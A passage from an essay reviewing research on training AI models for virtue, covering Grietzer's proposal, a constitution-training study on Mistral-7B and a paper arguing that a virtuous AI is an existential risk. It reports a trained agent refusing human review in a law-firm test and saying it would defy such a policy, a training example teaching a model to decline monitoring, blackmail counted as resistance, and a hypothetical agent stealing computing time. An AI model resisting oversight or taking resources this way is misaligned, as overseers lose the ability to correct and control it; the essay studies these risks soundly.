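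This would protect the data centre, but the protection would come from honesty and respect rather than mathematical excellence, so training an agent to be an excellent mathematician would not by itself make it safe. The rule also covers only one virtue at a time. An agent that could find a cure by taking the data centre might rate the act high for kindness and low for honesty, and Grietzer defers the question of how the virtues fit together.

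He does give checkable conditions for training. For example, an agent must be able to keep improving at its job without becoming less kind, as a manager can learn to manage better while staying considerate. Good actions must also give the agent the means to do more of them, as an actor in a small theatre gets better parts by acting well, without first having to gain political power.

A researcher could test both claims in a simulated institute where agents earn computing time by publishing proofs but can also take it from colleagues unnoticed. The researcher would train one group only on the quality of its mathematics and the other on honesty as well. If the first group took nothing, practices would have firmer boundaries than the data centre example suggests. If the second group learned to steal as soon as stealing gained it more computing time than publishing, or avoided only the kinds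 of theft it had seen in training, the central claim would be in doubt.

### Four characters from a thousand examples

Grietzer also claims that virtues are natural targets for training, meaning that a model can learn them easily and apply them in new situations. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant evidence. The researchers wrote four constitutions, based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, Aristotelian virtue and subordination to human authority. For each constitution, Mistral-7B, a small model trained only to be helpful, answered harmful requests, and a much larger model used the constitution to criticise and rewrite the answers. The researchers then trained the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

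Before this training, the small model gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. All four constitutions made it much safer, and the virtuous version was the safest. Other versions were trained on only one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the worst of these gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often on a test that covered many other kinds of harm.

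The researchers also asked each version whether it would endorse 360 statements typical of the different outlooks. They scored each version from 2 to 8, based on how its agreement with its own outlook ranked against its agreement with the other three outlooks and against the other three models. The virtuous versions scored 8 after both broad and narrow training. The subordinate versions scored 4 and 5, partly because they hedged so much. Random ranks would average 5.

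This result mildly supports Grietzer, because it shows that a model can pick up a recognisable outlook from a few hundred examples about something else. However, Mistral-7B already tended to agree with virtue-ethical statements before anyone trained it to, so its perfect score is partly due to that earlier tendency. Agreeing that one strives for honesty is also very different from acting honestly when lying would be advantageous. The result would be much weaker evidence if versions with these scores behaved alike on long tasks where the four outlooks recommend different actions.

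### The agent that would not accept a reviewer

A team that included some of the same researchers reached a more worrying conclusion about virtuous character. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) argue that the qualities of a flourishing agent, such as self-respect, independence and the pursuit of excellence, would be dangerous in a very powerful AI. The question is practical because, as they point out, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models aims at "a good, wise, and virtuous agent".

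They trained models in the same way with virtuous, subordinate and generic constitutions, then asked whether the models would endorse 779 statements on topics such as gaining power, escaping oversight and deferring to experts. In a further test, a model worked as an assistant in an organisation, and another model played a colleague who pressed it to give something up. In one case, an agent was deciding which of a law firm's documents were confidential, and a junior partner suggested, for no good reason, that a person should approve every decision. The virtuous agent argued that review would slow the work and teach nobody anything. When the partner said that this might become firm policy and asked whether the agent would then comply, it said no. The judge gave it 9 out of 10 for resistance.

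These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B. The last column averages the published scores for five kinds of pressure:

| Training | Risky answers to statements | Harmful requests carried out | Resistance under pressure (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers only | 49.8% | 11.1% | 4.83 |
| Virtuous constitution | 49.7% | 9.3% | 5.95 |
| "Be virtuous" and similar one-line instructions | 47.4% | 9.4% | not tested |
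| Subordinate constitution | 29.1% | 15.4% | 3.85 |

The subordinate model was easier to control but more willing to help with harm, which makes sense, since a model that obeys people will also obey bad ones. The case against training for virtue is less clear. Measured by the statements, training this model to be virtuous made it no riskier than training it only to be helpful. Some of the statements are also odd measures of danger, since they count it as risky to want to be more creative or to disagree that doctors usually know best about medical matters.

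Results from the smaller Mistral model support Del Pinal and colleagues better. After generic safety training, 32 per cent of its answers were risky, and training on a thousand further examples based on the virtuous constitution raised this to 53 per cent. But some of those examples dealt directly with power and oversight, including one that taught the model to decline constant monitoring because this would undermine its integrity. When the training covered only ordinary harms, the virtuous model's rate of risky answers was still 5 to 16 percentage points higher than the generic model's, depending on the amount of training.

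The resistance scores are the most troubling result because they measure conduct, and the virtuous model resisted more than the merely helpful one. Nearly half of that difference comes from scenarios about standing one's ground. The score also does not measure whether the model was right to resist. In a separate test, where models read that their organisation had made a decision about them, both blackmail and politely asking for reconsideration counted as acting against it.

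Much depends on what the researchers counted as virtue. Under their constitution, the model should judge instructions for itself, resist being shaped by approval, and regard its own rational flourishing as its ultimate good. It should value helping people as a way to exercise that excellence. An Aristotelian could reasonably object that a wise newcomer to a law firm would accept a reviewer, because she would know that her colleagues could not yet tell good judgement from confidence. Even so, the case shows a risk in Grietzer's proposal. The agent defended its independence by appealing to the quality of its work, and an agent devoted to excellence in a practice will often be able to make the same argument.

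The one-line instruction to be virtuous comes closer to testing virtue in general, because the model has to rely on its own idea of virtue. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test that version under pressure from a colleague. A follow-up experiment should do so, add a version whose constitution counts accountability and humility among the virtues, and score reasonable and unreasonable demands separately. If both versions still resisted reasonable oversight more than a merely helpful model did, the danger would come from virtue itself. If the version with the new constitution accepted a reviewer as readily as the subordinate model did, and still refused to help with harm, the danger would come from the ten articles that Del Pinal and colleagues wrote.
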